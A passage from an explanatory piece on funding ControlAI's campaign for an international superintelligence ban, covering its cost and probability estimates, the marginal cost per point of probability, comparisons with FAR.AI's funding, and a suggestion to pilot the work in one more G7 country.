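Miotti and colleagues estimate that with $50 million a year, ControlAI would have about a 10 per cent chance of achieving an international ban on superintelligence, and with $500 million a year, about 30 per cent. The smaller budget would pay for about 18 people to brief Congress, enough to meet every member within three to six months, and six more to brief state legislators. It would also more than triple the British team, fund similar work in the other G7 countries and the European Union, and buy around 2 billion advert views.

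They first posted the plan on a forum under the title *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*. They changed the title after a reader complained that its only support was a footnote in which they admitted reaching the probabilities "mostly by gut feeling". A donor also needs a different figure, which is how much the money would raise the chance of a ban. If the chance without the money is close to zero, the first $50 million a year buys ten percentage points at $5 million each, and the next $450 million buys 20 points at $22.5 million each.

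Research organisations already raise sums on this scale. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports a year of commitments to that one organisation from funders including Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. But FAR.AI does technical research, which Green-Lowe doesn't want to cut. The 202.5 governance researchers he counted would cost about $32 million a year if they also cost $160,000 each. Moving all of that money to ControlAI would still fall well short of $50 million, so a plan of this size would need new donors or money from technical research.

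Miotti and colleagues expect to repeat their British results in most other G7 countries, and a donor could fund the work in one or two of them before paying for the whole plan. If a new team in Italy recruited politicians as quickly as the British one did, the method would seem not to depend on a few talented advisers in London. The donor still wouldn't know how many of those politicians would have signed anyway.
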